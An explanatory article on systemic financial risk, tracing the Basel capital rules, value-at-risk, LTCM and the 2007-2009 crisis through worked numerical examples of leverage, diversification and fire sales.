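# Systemic risk management in finance: what it achieves and where it has failed

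## What systemic risk is and how it spreads

Systemic risk is the risk that distress spreads across financial firms or markets until the financial system stops providing its services. People and companies use these services to pay each other, borrow to buy houses and machinery, and pass on risks. Supervisors rely on three main tools to keep the services running. Capital requirements make banks fund part of their lending with their owners' money. Exposure limits cap what a firm may lose to one counterparty (the other side of a loan or trade). Stress tests estimate how a severe scenario would affect a firm or a whole system.

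As late as 2009, most G20 governments had no formal definition of what counts as systemic. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates national regulators) then wrote one for them in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). An event is systemic on this definition if damage to all or part of the financial system disrupts financial services and the disruption could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance. A sharp rise in the cost of a service also counts as a disruption. A stock market crash that makes people poorer, and even causes a recession, is not systemic on this definition if banks keep lending and payments go through. It becomes systemic once the fall in prices weakens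 lenders enough to make them cut credit.

The definition of systemic risk centers on harm to others. Each firm weighs its own risk against its own return and has little reason to consider the harm its failure would do to everyone else. The set of dangerous firms also changes with circumstances. IMF, BIS and FSB staff pointed out that in a weak economy, even the failure of a fairly unimportant firm can set off a general loss of confidence, and that a cluster of small firms can matter a great deal if they all get into trouble at once.

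### A bank's balance sheet

A bank might have assets of 100, mostly loans, and owe 95 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining 5 is its capital, which belongs to its owners. If some borrowers default and the assets lose 3% of their value, the bank still owes 95 but has only 97, so its capital falls to 2. A 5% loss would leave no capital. A larger loss would make the bank insolvent, meaning that its debts exceed its assets, and the loss beyond 5% would fall on those who lent to it.

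Most companies would survive a 5% fall in the value of their assets, but this bank would not because of its leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than the owners' funds could buy. The bank has 20 of assets for every 1 of capital, so each 1% loss on its assets removes a fifth of its capital. Regulators usually use the inverse measure, the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposures. The bank's ratio falls from 5% to about 2% after the 3% loss.

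Capital is a source of funding for a bank, as deposits are, and the bank has lent it out with the rest. But the bank need not repay capital and can skip the dividends on it, so capital can shrink without putting the bank in default. In *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) warn against saying, as bankers and journalists often do, that banks "hold" capital or set it aside.

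Capital is for losses beyond those a bank expects, since the bank can cover expected losses through the interest it charges. In the primer's example, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to pay nothing back. It can cover that loss by charging everyone slightly more than 5% interest. Losses beyond the expected ones are harder to estimate because they tend to come when many borrowers default together.

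A bank can also fail for lack of cash. Suppose that 10 of the 100 is cash, the other 90 is loans with years to run, and depositors ask for 30 within a week. The bank still has its capital of 5, but it is illiquid because it can pay out only 10. To raise the other 20, it has to sell loans quickly, and if buyers will pay only 80 for every 100 of loans, it must sell loans worth 25 on its books. The sale loses 5, so the shortage of cash has wiped out the bank's capital even though every borrower was paying on time. The reverse can also happen, because doubts about a bank's capital can lead creditors to withdraw their money, as Farag and colleagues note.

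### Four channels

Banks lend to one another all the time, so when one fails, its lenders can suffer direct losses on counterparties and become unable to pay their own creditors. If the example bank had lent 6 to a bank that failed and repaid nothing, its capital of 5 would not cover the loss. If the failed bank repaid half, the example bank would survive with capital of 2, leaving it less able to absorb further losses. Banks can try to protect themselves by lending smaller sums to more counterparties, but *Default Cascades* (Stiglitz and co-authors, 2012), which models firms that both borrow and lend, found that this does not always make system-wide defaults less likely.

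Common exposure can harm many firms at once, even if they owe each other nothing. In a town with one big factory, the baker, the landlord and the garage all lose their customers when the factory closes. Banks share an exposure in this way when they have lent against houses in the same region, or when they depend on the same source of funding, risk model or supplier.

Losses also spread through fire sales, which are forced sales that lower prices and so force others to sell. A firm that holds the same assets loses money even if it had no plans to sell. It often cannot wait for prices to recover, because it has to value what it owns at current prices and its lenders react to the result. If the example bank owns 30 of a bond that a troubled rival is dumping, and the price drops by 10%, the bank loses 3. That is the same loss it would take if its own borrowers defaulted on 3, and it may have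 to sell assets itself to bring its leverage back down. Insurers are exposed in the same way. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2021), a study of what happens when insurers share risk models, warns that similar portfolios can make sell-offs worse.

A rumour of a petrol shortage can cause one, because drivers who expect others to fill up do best to get there first. Depositors face the same choice. The illiquid bank above could easily pay the first 10 of withdrawals, so it made sense to withdraw early. A run can also spread to banks with no known problems. When one bank fails, depositors elsewhere may suspect, sometimes correctly, that their own bank made similar loans or lent to the failed bank.

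In a crisis the channels reinforce each other. Runs force sales, the sales push down prices, and lower prices give depositors new reasons to doubt their banks. Economists call this risk endogenous because participants create it by reacting to one another, whereas an earthquake or a war comes from outside the financial system. *Measuring the stability of the banking system* (Covi and Škrinjarić, 2025) estimates this risk for British banks, using a model in which problems with capital and cash make each other worse. *Beyond the sum of its parts*, a SUERF brief on the same research, reports that in data for 2015 to 2024 the average bank had a 0.7% chance of default within a year. About a third of that came from amplification, meaning the banks' own responses and the constraints on their balance sheets. This share is a model's estimate from a decade in which no large British bank failed, and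 it could well be different in a very bad year.

### Why safe banks can make an unsafe system

Investors are usually advised to diversify, which means spreading their money over assets that are unlikely to lose value together. This is mostly good advice for a single bank, but it is less clearly good for a system of banks, as an example with just two banks can show.

Suppose two banks each hold a different asset, and each asset has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the other. If a bank fails whenever its asset does, both banks fail together 1% of the time, and at least one fails 19% of the time. Now the banks swap half their holdings, so that each has half of both assets. If a bank can survive losing half its holdings, both banks still fail together 1% of the time, but neither ever fails alone. If it can't, the failure of either asset makes both banks fail, so they fail together 19%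 of the time.

Much therefore depends on how large the losses are compared with the capital. In the network model in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* (Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez, 2013), diversification became harmful once about 2% of the shocks came from a fat-tailed distribution, one in which very large losses are much more common than under a bell curve.

In the bad case of the all-or-nothing example, the swap also raises each bank's own chance of failing from 10% to 19%, so a sensible bank would refuse it. A harder problem arises when a swap is in every bank's own interest but still makes a joint failure more likely. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that this can happen, using an argument Wagner first circulated in 2006, before the crisis. *Pooling intensifies joint failure risk* (Shaffer, 1989) had made the argument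 earlier.

*How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) restates Wagner's model with explicit formulas, for assets that can lose part of their value. Suppose two banks each hold a different asset. Each asset is equally likely to end up worth anything between 0 and 100, independently of the other, and a bank fails if its holdings are worth less than 10. Each bank then fails 10% of the time, and both fail 1% of the time. If they swap half their holdings, they have the same portfolio, and both fail whenever the two assets add up to less than 20. On a 100 by 100 square of all possible outcomes, the separate banks fail together in a 10 by 10 corner square, which is 1% of the area. The mixed banks fail in a corner triangle with two sides of 20, which is 2%. The triangle contains the whole of the small square plus other outcomes, such as one asset worth 3 and the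 other 15. In that case only one bank would fail without the swap, but after it both have holdings worth 9 and fail.

The formulas also cover smaller swaps:

| Share of its assets each bank swaps | A given bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Each bank gets most of the benefit from the first assets it swaps, but most of the added risk of joint failure comes from the last. Whether the banks should swap half their assets rather than 20% depends on how much worse it is to lose both banks than to lose one. If a single failure costs 1 and a double failure costs more than 5, swapping 20% has a lower expected cost than swapping half. Such a ratio is plausible, because when one bank fails another can take over its customers, but when all of them fail no bank can. Wagner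 concludes that once joint failures carry extra costs, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best amount may be arbitrarily low. Nicholas Beale and co-authors described the same problem as a regulator's dilemma between letting each bank make itself as stable as it can and requiring some difference between banks for the sake of the system.

Cadenas and colleagues accept the arithmetic but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. Banks and regulators commonly measure risk by value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small stated probability. By that measure, for a wide range of swaps, diversification lowers the risk of each bank. It also does not raise the risk of the system if the two banks' positions are added together, because an equal swap leaves the total unchanged. But adding the positions treats the two banks as one merged bank, in which the surplus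 of one covers the shortfall of the other. In a real failure, the depositors of the failed bank have no claim on the other bank's capital. The objection seems more useful as an explanation of why banks and supervisors could overlook the danger, since the measure they were using does not capture it.

Left to themselves, banks probably become too similar. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* lists several reasons. One is that governments are likely to rescue banks that fail together, so it is somewhat safer for a bank to fail alongside others than alone. Another is that a bank that copies others does not take into account the risk this creates for them.

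This is the case for separating two kinds of regulation. Microprudential rules aim to keep each firm sound. Macroprudential rules aim to keep the whole system stable, so they have to account for what firms have in common and how they react to one another. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority has been responsible for individual firms and the Financial Policy Committee for the system since 2013. The two aims can conflict. *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails?* (Zhou, 2010) presents a model in which a capital requirement leads each firm to take less risk but also ties the firms' fortunes more closely together.

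### What each tool is for

Capital requirements are the most general of the three tools. Capital absorbs losses whether they come from a failed counterparty, a shared bad investment or a fire sale, and depositors have less reason to run from a bank that has plenty of it. But capital cannot supply cash during a run, so regulators added separate liquidity rules after the 2007–2008 crisis. The Bank of England's *The prudential liquidity framework* (2022) describes the two main rules. Banks must keep a stock of high-quality liquid assets, which they can quickly turn into cash, and must fund themselves from stable sources over a longer period.

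Exposure limits cap direct losses between counterparties. If no bank may lose more than a set fraction of its capital to any other, one bank's failure should not by itself bring down another. The limits do little about common exposure, since two banks that owe each other nothing can comply and still own the same bad loans.

Stress tests are mainly a way to detect systemic risk. Supervisors put many banks through the same scenario at once to see whether one shock would hit all of them, so the tests are well suited to finding common exposures. They can also cover fire sales and runs, but only if the testers model how firms and depositors would react, which is much harder than adding up losses on loans. If a test shows that a bank has too little capital, supervisors can ask it to hold more.

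## The first international capital rules, 1974 to 2007

In 1974 German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank that traded heavily in foreign currencies. It was 4:30 p.m. in Germany and 10:30 a.m. in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks that day, and they never received the dollars they were due in New York. Bankers call the risk of paying one currency without receiving the other Herstatt risk, a term that *The Basel Committee, Basel I and Basel II* (2007) traces to the closure. Lending between banks in New York came to a standstill, and several other institutions nearly collapsed, according to *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*, a page from Citéco, a Paris museum of economics.

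At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of rich countries, set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The failure of Franklin National Bank in the United States also contributed to the decision, according to the BIS's *History*. Charles Goodhart, who wrote a history of the Committee's early years, found that the governors worried most about turmoil in currency markets and whether international capital flows could continue.

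The Committee cannot make law, so its members agree on minimum standards and each country writes them into its own rules. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the early work dealt with who should supervise a bank's foreign branches. Capital became the main subject in the early 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis began and members saw the capital ratios of the largest international banks falling as the risks grew. A country that tightened its rules alone would have put its banks at a disadvantage, so members wanted a common minimum.

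### Basel I

The 1988 agreement, now usually called Basel I, required banks to have capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. To calculate its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage meant to reflect its risk and adds up the results. If a bank lends 100 to a government with a weight of 0% and 100 to a company with a weight of 100%, its risk-weighted assets are 100 and it needs capital of 8, all of it for the loan to the company.

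In September 1993 the Committee reported that the G10's large international banks met the minimum. Almost every country with such banks eventually adopted the accord. But its crude risk weights depended mainly on the type of borrower, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a struggling one. A Cato Institute paper lists these broad "buckets" among the accord's most commonly criticized features.

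Banks could take advantage of this without breaking any rule. Suppose a safe company pays 5% on its loan and a risky one pays 9%, and the bank must hold capital of 8 against each loan of 100. A bank that wants to earn more on its owners' money can sell the safe loan and make another risky one. Its reported capital ratio stays the same, but its chance of failing rises. Economists call this regulatory capital arbitrage, and Hall's *Basel II* gives it as one reason the accord had stopped working as intended.

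### Value-at-risk and the 1996 rule

Basel I dealt almost entirely with credit risk (the risk that borrowers don't repay), according to the summary of the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988). By the 1990s large banks also held big trading portfolios of bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). These portfolios could lose money in a day even if nobody defaulted.

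Many trading firms measured this risk by value-at-risk, often at the 99% level, meaning that losses should exceed the figure only one time in a hundred. One simple way to estimate the daily figure is to apply each of the last 500 trading days' price changes to today's portfolio and take the fifth-worst result. Banks often multiplied the daily figure by the square root of ten, about 3.2, to get a ten-day figure.

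In 1996 the Basel Committee let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate their capital requirements for trading. Banks had to calculate value-at-risk daily at the 99% level, using a ten-day holding period and at least one year of past data. The capital charge was the higher of the previous day's value-at-risk and three times the average of the last sixty business days. For example, a bank with an average of 10 needed capital of 30. If its value-at-risk then jumped to 20 and stayed there, the charge would barely move at first and would climb to 60 over about three months.

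Supporters argued that a bank's own model described its risks better than any broad rule could. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* reports that some wanted to drop the multiplier of three for banks with accurate models. A rule in the Federal Register (1996) made the approach compulsory from January 1998 for US banks with significant trading risk.

*An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) describes some odd properties of value-at-risk. The measure gives the threshold of a bad loss but not the size of the losses beyond it. A portfolio with a value-at-risk of $1 million might lose at most $1.1 million, or as much as $100 million. A trader can also use options to move losses past the threshold, where the measure no longer counts them.

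Value-at-risk can also penalise diversification. Suppose a bond has a 0.8% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Its value-at-risk at the 99% level is zero, because the chance of a default is below 1%. A bank that owns two such bonds from unconnected companies has a 1.6% chance of at least one default, so its value-at-risk is 100. If it put all the money into one of the bonds, its value-at-risk would be zero.

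### Long-Term Capital Management

The models failed publicly within months of the American deadline, though at a firm that the Basel rules did not cover. The firm, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. It started in 1994 and earned about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996. The main source on what followed is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators.

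Many of LTCM's trades were bets that two prices would move closer together. It might buy a bond and sell short a similar but more expensive one, which meant borrowing the second bond and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. The profit on each trade was small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors but kept its positions about the same size, which left it with $4.8 billion of capital and $129 billion of assets. The Working Group put the leverage at 28 to 1. At that level, a fall of less than 4% in the value of the assets would wipe out the fund. This leverage was high for a hedge fund, but the five largest investment banks averaged 27 to 1 a year later.

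On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors everywhere sold risky assets and bought the safest ones, so the price gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow grew wider. LTCM had spread its money over many countries and markets, but it was making much the same bet in all of them. It lost $1.8 billion in August and ended the month with $2.3 billion of capital and still over $125 billion of assets, a ratio of more than 50 to 1.

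LTCM could not shrink quickly because it was too large for its markets. It held more than 5% of all open contracts in several futures markets, and well over 10% in a few. People often describe its positions as crowded trades, meaning that many firms held them at once and needed to make the same trades to exit. The Working Group's evidence partly supports this description, since other firms lost money on the same price moves and LTCM's creditors owned assets whose prices would have fallen in a forced sale. This suggests a common exposure but doesn't establish that rivals had copied the fund.

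LTCM estimated that its default would cost its 17 largest counterparties between $3 billion and $5 billion in total. On September 23, 14 of its counterparties agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged a deal but contributed no money.

Many of those firms had capped their own dealings with LTCM, but none had checked its total borrowing. They held collateral (assets a lender can sell if the borrower fails to pay), but it mostly covered what LTCM owed them at current prices and left little margin in case prices moved before they could sell it. LTCM disclosed very little, and its creditors accepted this because of its reputation and the business it brought them. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets added that even a better-informed creditor would have tried only to protect itself.

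The Working Group recommended more disclosure by hedge funds, stricter checks by their lenders and bank capital rules that followed risk more closely. It considered capital requirements for hedge funds themselves but did not recommend them, partly because the funds might move abroad. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, went further on one point, calling in its full title for regulators to pay more attention to systemic risk. Baker (2000) noted in *Hedge Fund Leverage Report Released* that an international working group of officials neither endorsed nor ruled out direct regulation of hedge funds.

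The Working Group's advice is in some tension with its findings. It found that LTCM's models, and apparently those of its creditors, had underestimated both the size of the possible losses and the chance that they would occur together. It then asked for bank capital to depend more closely on measured risk. It wanted regulators to check the models against actual results and supplement them with stress tests, but in practice a bank would still measure its risk with a model of the same general kind.

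### The Basel II formula

The Basel Committee published its first proposal for Basel II in June 1999, two months after the Working Group's report, and the final version in June 2004. Basel II kept the 8% minimum but changed how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. It also gave supervisors a larger role in reviewing each bank and required banks to disclose more.

Banks on the simpler approach used credit ratings. In a draft, the Basel Committee (2003) gave loans to governments rated AA- or better a weight of 0%, rising to 150% for governments rated below B-. Banks with their supervisor's approval could instead use the internal ratings-based approach, estimating each borrower's risk themselves and putting the estimates into a formula.

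The Committee argued that such rules would make capital reflect the risks a bank actually takes, give banks a reason to get better at measuring those risks, and leave less room for the arbitrage that had weakened Basel I. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) adds that funding every loan entirely with capital would waste money that could go into profitable investments, because a bank is very unlikely to lose its whole loan book in a year. Supervisors therefore have to choose how small a chance of insolvency they will accept and set capital to match.

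Before an adjustment for the length of the loan, the formula is:

K = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)) − PD]

K is the capital a bank needs, as a share of the amount it has lent. PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan that the bank then loses. N(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x, and N⁻¹ converts that share back into x.

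The formula comes from a model in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. The value of those assets at the end of the year depends partly on the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and partly on factors specific to the company. The correlation ρ (rho) sets how much the economy matters. When ρ is 0, the economy has no effect, and when ρ is 1, either all borrowers with the same PD default or none do.

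Take a loan with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, and set ρ at 0.20. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. N⁻¹(0.01) is -2.33, so the borrower defaults if its fortunes end up more than 2.33 standard deviations below average.
2. N⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09. This stands for an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse.
3. Multiplying 3.09 by √0.20 gives 1.38, the part of the fall that the economy causes by itself. The borrower is now only 0.94 away from default.
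4. Dividing -0.94 by √0.80, the weight on the borrower's own luck, gives -1.06. About 14.6% of a bell curve lies below that point, so in the terrible year 14.6% of such borrowers default instead of 1%.
5. Subtracting the 1% of defaults that the bank expects anyway, and covers through interest, leaves 13.6%. Multiplying by 45% gives capital of about 6.1% of the loan.

Changing the correlation alone makes a large difference:

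| Correlation (ρ) | Borrowers who default in the terrible year | Capital per 100 of loans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 7.7% | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 14.6% | 6.1 |
| 0.40 | 31.6% | 13.8 |

When the correlation ρ is zero, the required capital is also zero, because in a very large set of unconnected loans the same share defaults every year. Raising ρ from 0.20 to 0.40 more than doubles the required capital, even though each borrower is as likely to default as before. The result therefore depends heavily on ρ, which cannot be estimated from any single loan.

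The Committee, not the banks, set the correlation by rule, based on data from G10 supervisors. For large companies it ran from 0.24 for the safest borrowers down to 0.12 for the riskiest, because the Committee reasoned that a weak company is more likely to fail for reasons of its own. At a 1% probability of default it was about 0.19. For mortgages it was always 0.15. A correlation of 0.40 was therefore well above any the rules allowed for.

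The maturity adjustment then raised the capital charge for longer loans, since their borrowers have more time to deteriorate. For a two-and-a-half-year loan to a company with a PD of 1%, it multiplies the capital by about 1.26. With the Committee's own correlation, the requirement is 7.4 per 100 lent. The same loan would require 2.4 if the company's PD were 0.1%, and 12.0 if it were 5%. These differences removed much of banks' reason to sell safe loans and keep risky ones.

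### What the formula leaves out

The Committee wanted the capital required for a loan to depend only on that loan, whatever else the bank owned. Otherwise a bank would have had to recalculate the charge on every loan whenever its portfolio changed, which the Committee thought too complex for most banks and supervisors. To make this possible, the formula assumed that a bank had a very large number of small loans and a single source of shared risk. The formula added no charge if a bank had lent too much to one industry, so its supervisor had to notice and act.

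The formula also sets each bank's capital without considering what other banks own. Two banks that own the same loans need as much capital as two banks whose loans have nothing in common. The one-in-a-thousand standard is also less reassuring for a system than for a single bank. In the model, the shared risk is something like the state of the world economy, so if every bank had only the minimum capital, the same terrible year would wipe out the capital of all of them. The chance that all the banks fail together would then be one in a thousand, the same as the chance that any given bank fails.

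The formula also leaves out endogenous risk, because it treats the economy as an outside event that banks cannot make worse. The rules came closest to covering this by having banks estimate their LGDs for a downturn, when the houses or machines behind a loan might sell for less. But a bank making that estimate could not know how many others would be selling at the same time.

### The 2001 warning

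Seven academics sent *An Academic Response to Basel II* to the Committee in May 2001, while the rules were still a draft. The paper welcomed the attempt to make capital requirements more sensitive to risk and to strengthen supervision. Its main objection was that banks' risk models ignored endogenous risk, which market participants create through their own actions. This omission does little harm in calm times, because traders with different views and needs make trades that roughly cancel out. In a crisis, the paper argued, banks that use similar models will try to protect themselves in the same way at the same time.

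Suppose ten banks each hold bonds worth 1,000. Their models estimate value-at-risk at 1% of the holding, or 10, which is the most their capital allows. A shock then doubles the measured risk, so each bank has to sell half its bonds or raise new capital, which is slow and expensive in a crisis. One bank could easily sell to the other nine, but when all ten sell, bonds worth 5,000 reach the market with few buyers. The price falls, which raises measured risk again and forces more sales, even though every bank has correctly followed its model and the regulations.

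Daníelsson and colleagues cited simulations by members of their group in which traders differed in how much risk they would accept. A value-at-risk limit had the greatest effect on the bolder traders, who would otherwise have bought when others had to sell. With the limit in place, prices were lower and shocks had larger and longer effects. A market could collapse when it would have survived without the limit.

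They also pointed to October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days. Banks, hedge funds and ordinary companies had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy dollar assets, and they all tried to exit the trade at the same time. This is good evidence that crowded trades are dangerous, but weaker evidence against capital rules, since many of the firms in the trade were not subject to any. The claim that regulation would make banks more alike rested mostly on the simulations.

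The academics also expected Basel II to make booms and recessions worse. Under its formula, if a recession raised the PD of every loan in a bank's book from 1% to 5%, an extreme case, the capital the bank needed would rise from 7.4 to 12.0 per 100 of loans. A bank with no spare capital and no way to raise more would have to cut its lending by almost 40%, just when companies most needed to borrow. In a boom, lower PDs would reduce the capital required and let banks lend too much.

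How serious this was depended on how banks estimated PD. The Committee wanted averages for normal business conditions, which should move slowly. The critics replied that banks' internal ratings usually followed the current state of the economy. The critics did not have a complete remedy either. Capital charges could vary with the business cycle, but the cycle is very hard to forecast, and some countries were separating bank supervision from the central banks that managed the economy. The critics hoped that supervisors would use their discretion in a crisis, and ended their introduction with the plea "Reconsider before it is too late." Two years later Danielsson (2003) still found the idea of risk-sensitive capital "intuitively appealing" but thought that Basel II might increase risk both for single banks and for the whole system.

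The final version, issued in 2004, still relied mainly on banks' own estimates. As a precaution, the Basel Committee limited how far capital could fall at first. From the end of 2006, a bank using the formula had to hold at least 95% of the capital Basel I would have required, and this floor was due to drop to 90% and then 80% over the next two years. Banks therefore had little time to use the formula before the crisis began in 2007, although many had been using value-at-risk for their trading books for about a decade.

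## Why the rules failed in 2007 to 2009

European banks moved to Basel II only during 2007 and 2008, and large American banks were still on Basel I when the crisis began, so most of the bad lending happened under the 1988 rules and their later amendments. American house prices stopped rising around the end of 2006 and then fell by almost 18% on a national index. The losses brought down banks, funds and an insurer in the United States and Europe, and most had met their capital requirements.

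### Mortgage securities with safe ratings

By the 2000s many American lenders sold the mortgages they made to legal vehicles, which raised the money by selling securities in slices. Suppose such a vehicle owns mortgages worth 100. The lowest slice takes the first 5 of any losses, a middle slice takes the next 5, and the top slice of 90 loses nothing until losses pass 10. If 4% of borrowers default and the vehicle recovers half of each defaulted loan, it loses 2. Even if 16% default, it loses 8 and the top slice loses nothing. Rating agencies gave top slices like this one their best rating, AAA.

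Middle slices were harder to sell, so banks pooled them from many vehicles and sliced the pool again to make a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Most of the CDO also got a AAA rating. That rating made sense if mortgages in different places defaulted at different times, because a few worthless middle slices would not hurt the top of the CDO. But a national fall in house prices could push losses past 10 in every vehicle at once. Every middle slice would then be worthless, and so would the whole CDO, including its top slice. As in the Basel II formula, the risk depended almost entirely on how correlated the losses were.

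The capital rules relied on the ratings. Under the American version of Basel I, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA-rated mortgage-backed securities. At that level, a 2% fall in the price of the securities would wipe out the capital behind them. The requirement could be even lower for securities in the trading book, where banks calculated it using value-at-risk models and a few years of calm prices. The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgage securities in 2007. In a report to shareholders, the bank attributed much of the loss to the top slices of CDOs, which its risk models had treated as close to riskless.

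### Conduits

Banks also ran conduits, legally separate vehicles that bought loans and securities with three to five years left to run. The conduits funded these purchases with asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within 30 days, so they had to keep borrowing to repay earlier lenders. The amount of this debt outstanding doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007 (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013, *Securitization without risk transfer*).

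The buyers were mainly money market funds, which wanted something very safe, so the banks promised to buy back the paper if the conduit could not repay it. Regulators distinguished two main kinds of promise. A credit guarantee applied whatever happened to the conduit's assets, and a bank that gave one needed as much capital as if it owned the assets. A liquidity guarantee applied only while the assets were not in default. Regulators regarded it as help with a temporary shortage of cash, and for years American banks needed no capital for it.

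Banks then defined default so that investors could almost always be repaid before it occurred. A typical contract counted an asset as in default once its rating fell below investment grade. That usually happens slowly and after warnings, so investors whose paper matured within days or weeks could be repaid first, at the bank's expense. In 2004 American regulators set the capital requirement for these guarantees at a tenth of the normal one. A bank that needed $8 of capital for $100 of company loans on its own books needed only $0.80 to guarantee the same loans in a conduit, although it bore almost the same risk.

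Acharya and colleagues have good evidence that saving capital was an important reason banks used conduits, though banks could also have had others, such as serving customers who wanted to sell their invoices. Conduit growth stalled in 2001, when Enron's collapse led officials to consider tougher treatment, and picked up again after the lenient decision of 2004. Spain and Portugal did not allow the capital saving, and their banks did not sponsor conduits. Among large banks, those with less equity relative to total assets issued more paper under liquidity guarantees, but not under the other kinds of guarantee, which saved no capital.

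On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight commercial paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main rate. Many investors refused to renew their loans, and by December only $833 billion of paper was left. IKB, a medium-sized German lender, had already needed a rescue. It had guaranteed a conduit with $16.7 billion of paper, backed almost entirely by AAA-rated CDOs and similar pools of loans.

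The outside investors lost very little. Only 2.5% of the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and everyone with a liquidity guarantee got all their money back. The banks bore the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimated at between $68 billion and $204 billion. This range is rough because it assumes that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

### Runs on short-term funding

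Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, got less than a quarter of its funding from ordinary depositors and depended on investors for most of the rest. In July 2007 its regulator approved it to use Basel II's internal ratings-based approach, which cut the capital it had to hold, and the lender announced a 30% increase in its dividend. In August investors stopped buying securities backed by mortgages. Most of Northern Rock's borrowers were still paying, but it could not replace its funding and asked the Bank of England for an emergency loan. The BBC reported this on September 13, and the next morning depositors queued outside the branches, weeks after professional investors had stopped lending.

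Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, borrowed much of its money through repos, loans in which the borrower hands over securities as collateral and often has to repay the next day. A nervous lender can refuse to renew the loan. In September 2008 Lehman's repo lenders reduced their loans or demanded more collateral, and on September 15 the bank filed for bankruptcy with assets of $639 billion.

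One of Lehman's creditors was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund of about $62 billion. Money market funds let investors withdraw at a fixed price of a dollar a share, but they have no capital to absorb losses. The fund owned $785 million of Lehman's debt, just over 1% of its assets. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, it marked its shares down to 97 cents. Investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds in about a week, and stopped only after the US Treasury guaranteed them. The run cut off short-term loans that banks and ordinary companies relied on. The capital rules could not have prevented this because they did not apply to the funds, and no international standard yet limited how much a bank could borrow overnight.

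### Protection from a single seller

A bank could also reduce its capital requirement by buying credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower or a security defaults. At the end of 2007, AIG, an American insurer rated AAA until 2005, had sold $527 billion of this protection on supposedly very safe slices of debt. According to its annual report, $379 billion of this was for financial institutions, mostly in Europe, that wanted relief from capital requirements rather than protection from losses. The swaps let each bank rely on AIG's good credit instead of that of many weaker borrowers, but they also concentrated a large amount of risk in one firm, which the banking rules did not require to hold capital against it.

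The contracts that hurt AIG most covered about $78 billion of CDOs. They required AIG to hand over collateral if the CDOs fell in price or if its own rating dropped, even before any default. Rating agencies downgraded AIG on the day of Lehman's bankruptcy, which set off new demands for collateral. AIG's separate securities lending business needed cash at the same time. The Federal Reserve offered AIG up to $85 billion the next day.

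As with LTCM ten years before, each customer knew what AIG had promised it, but none could see the total.

### Forced sales

Leverage makes forced sales much larger than the losses that set them off. A firm with assets of 100 and capital of 10 has leverage of 10. If prices fall by 1%, its assets are worth 99 and its capital is 9. If it wants to keep its leverage at 10, it can now hold assets of only 90, so it has to sell 9 and use the money to repay debt.

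If many firms do this together, the price falls again. Each firm then loses money on the 90 it kept and has to sell more. The table follows these rounds until they die out, assuming that later sales move the price in proportion to their size:

| Price fall caused by selling the first 9 | Total each firm sells | Total price fall | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 0.5% | 16 | 1.9% | 8.2 |
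| 1% | 37 | 5% | 5.9 |

The effect of sales on the price doubles from the second row to the third, but the capital lost more than doubles, from 1.8 to 4.1. Higher leverage also makes the spiral worse. At leverage of 30, which was typical of big investment banks before the crisis, a bank with 100 of assets has capital of 3.3, and the first 1% fall in prices forces it to sell 29 of assets.

Lenders can force further sales by lending less against the same securities. If they used to lend 90 against securities worth 100 and now lend only 80, the firm's leverage can't exceed 5. With capital of 9, it can hold only 45 of assets, so it has to sell 54 instead of 9. A minimum capital ratio doesn't prevent this, because a bank can restore its ratio by selling assets as well as by raising capital.

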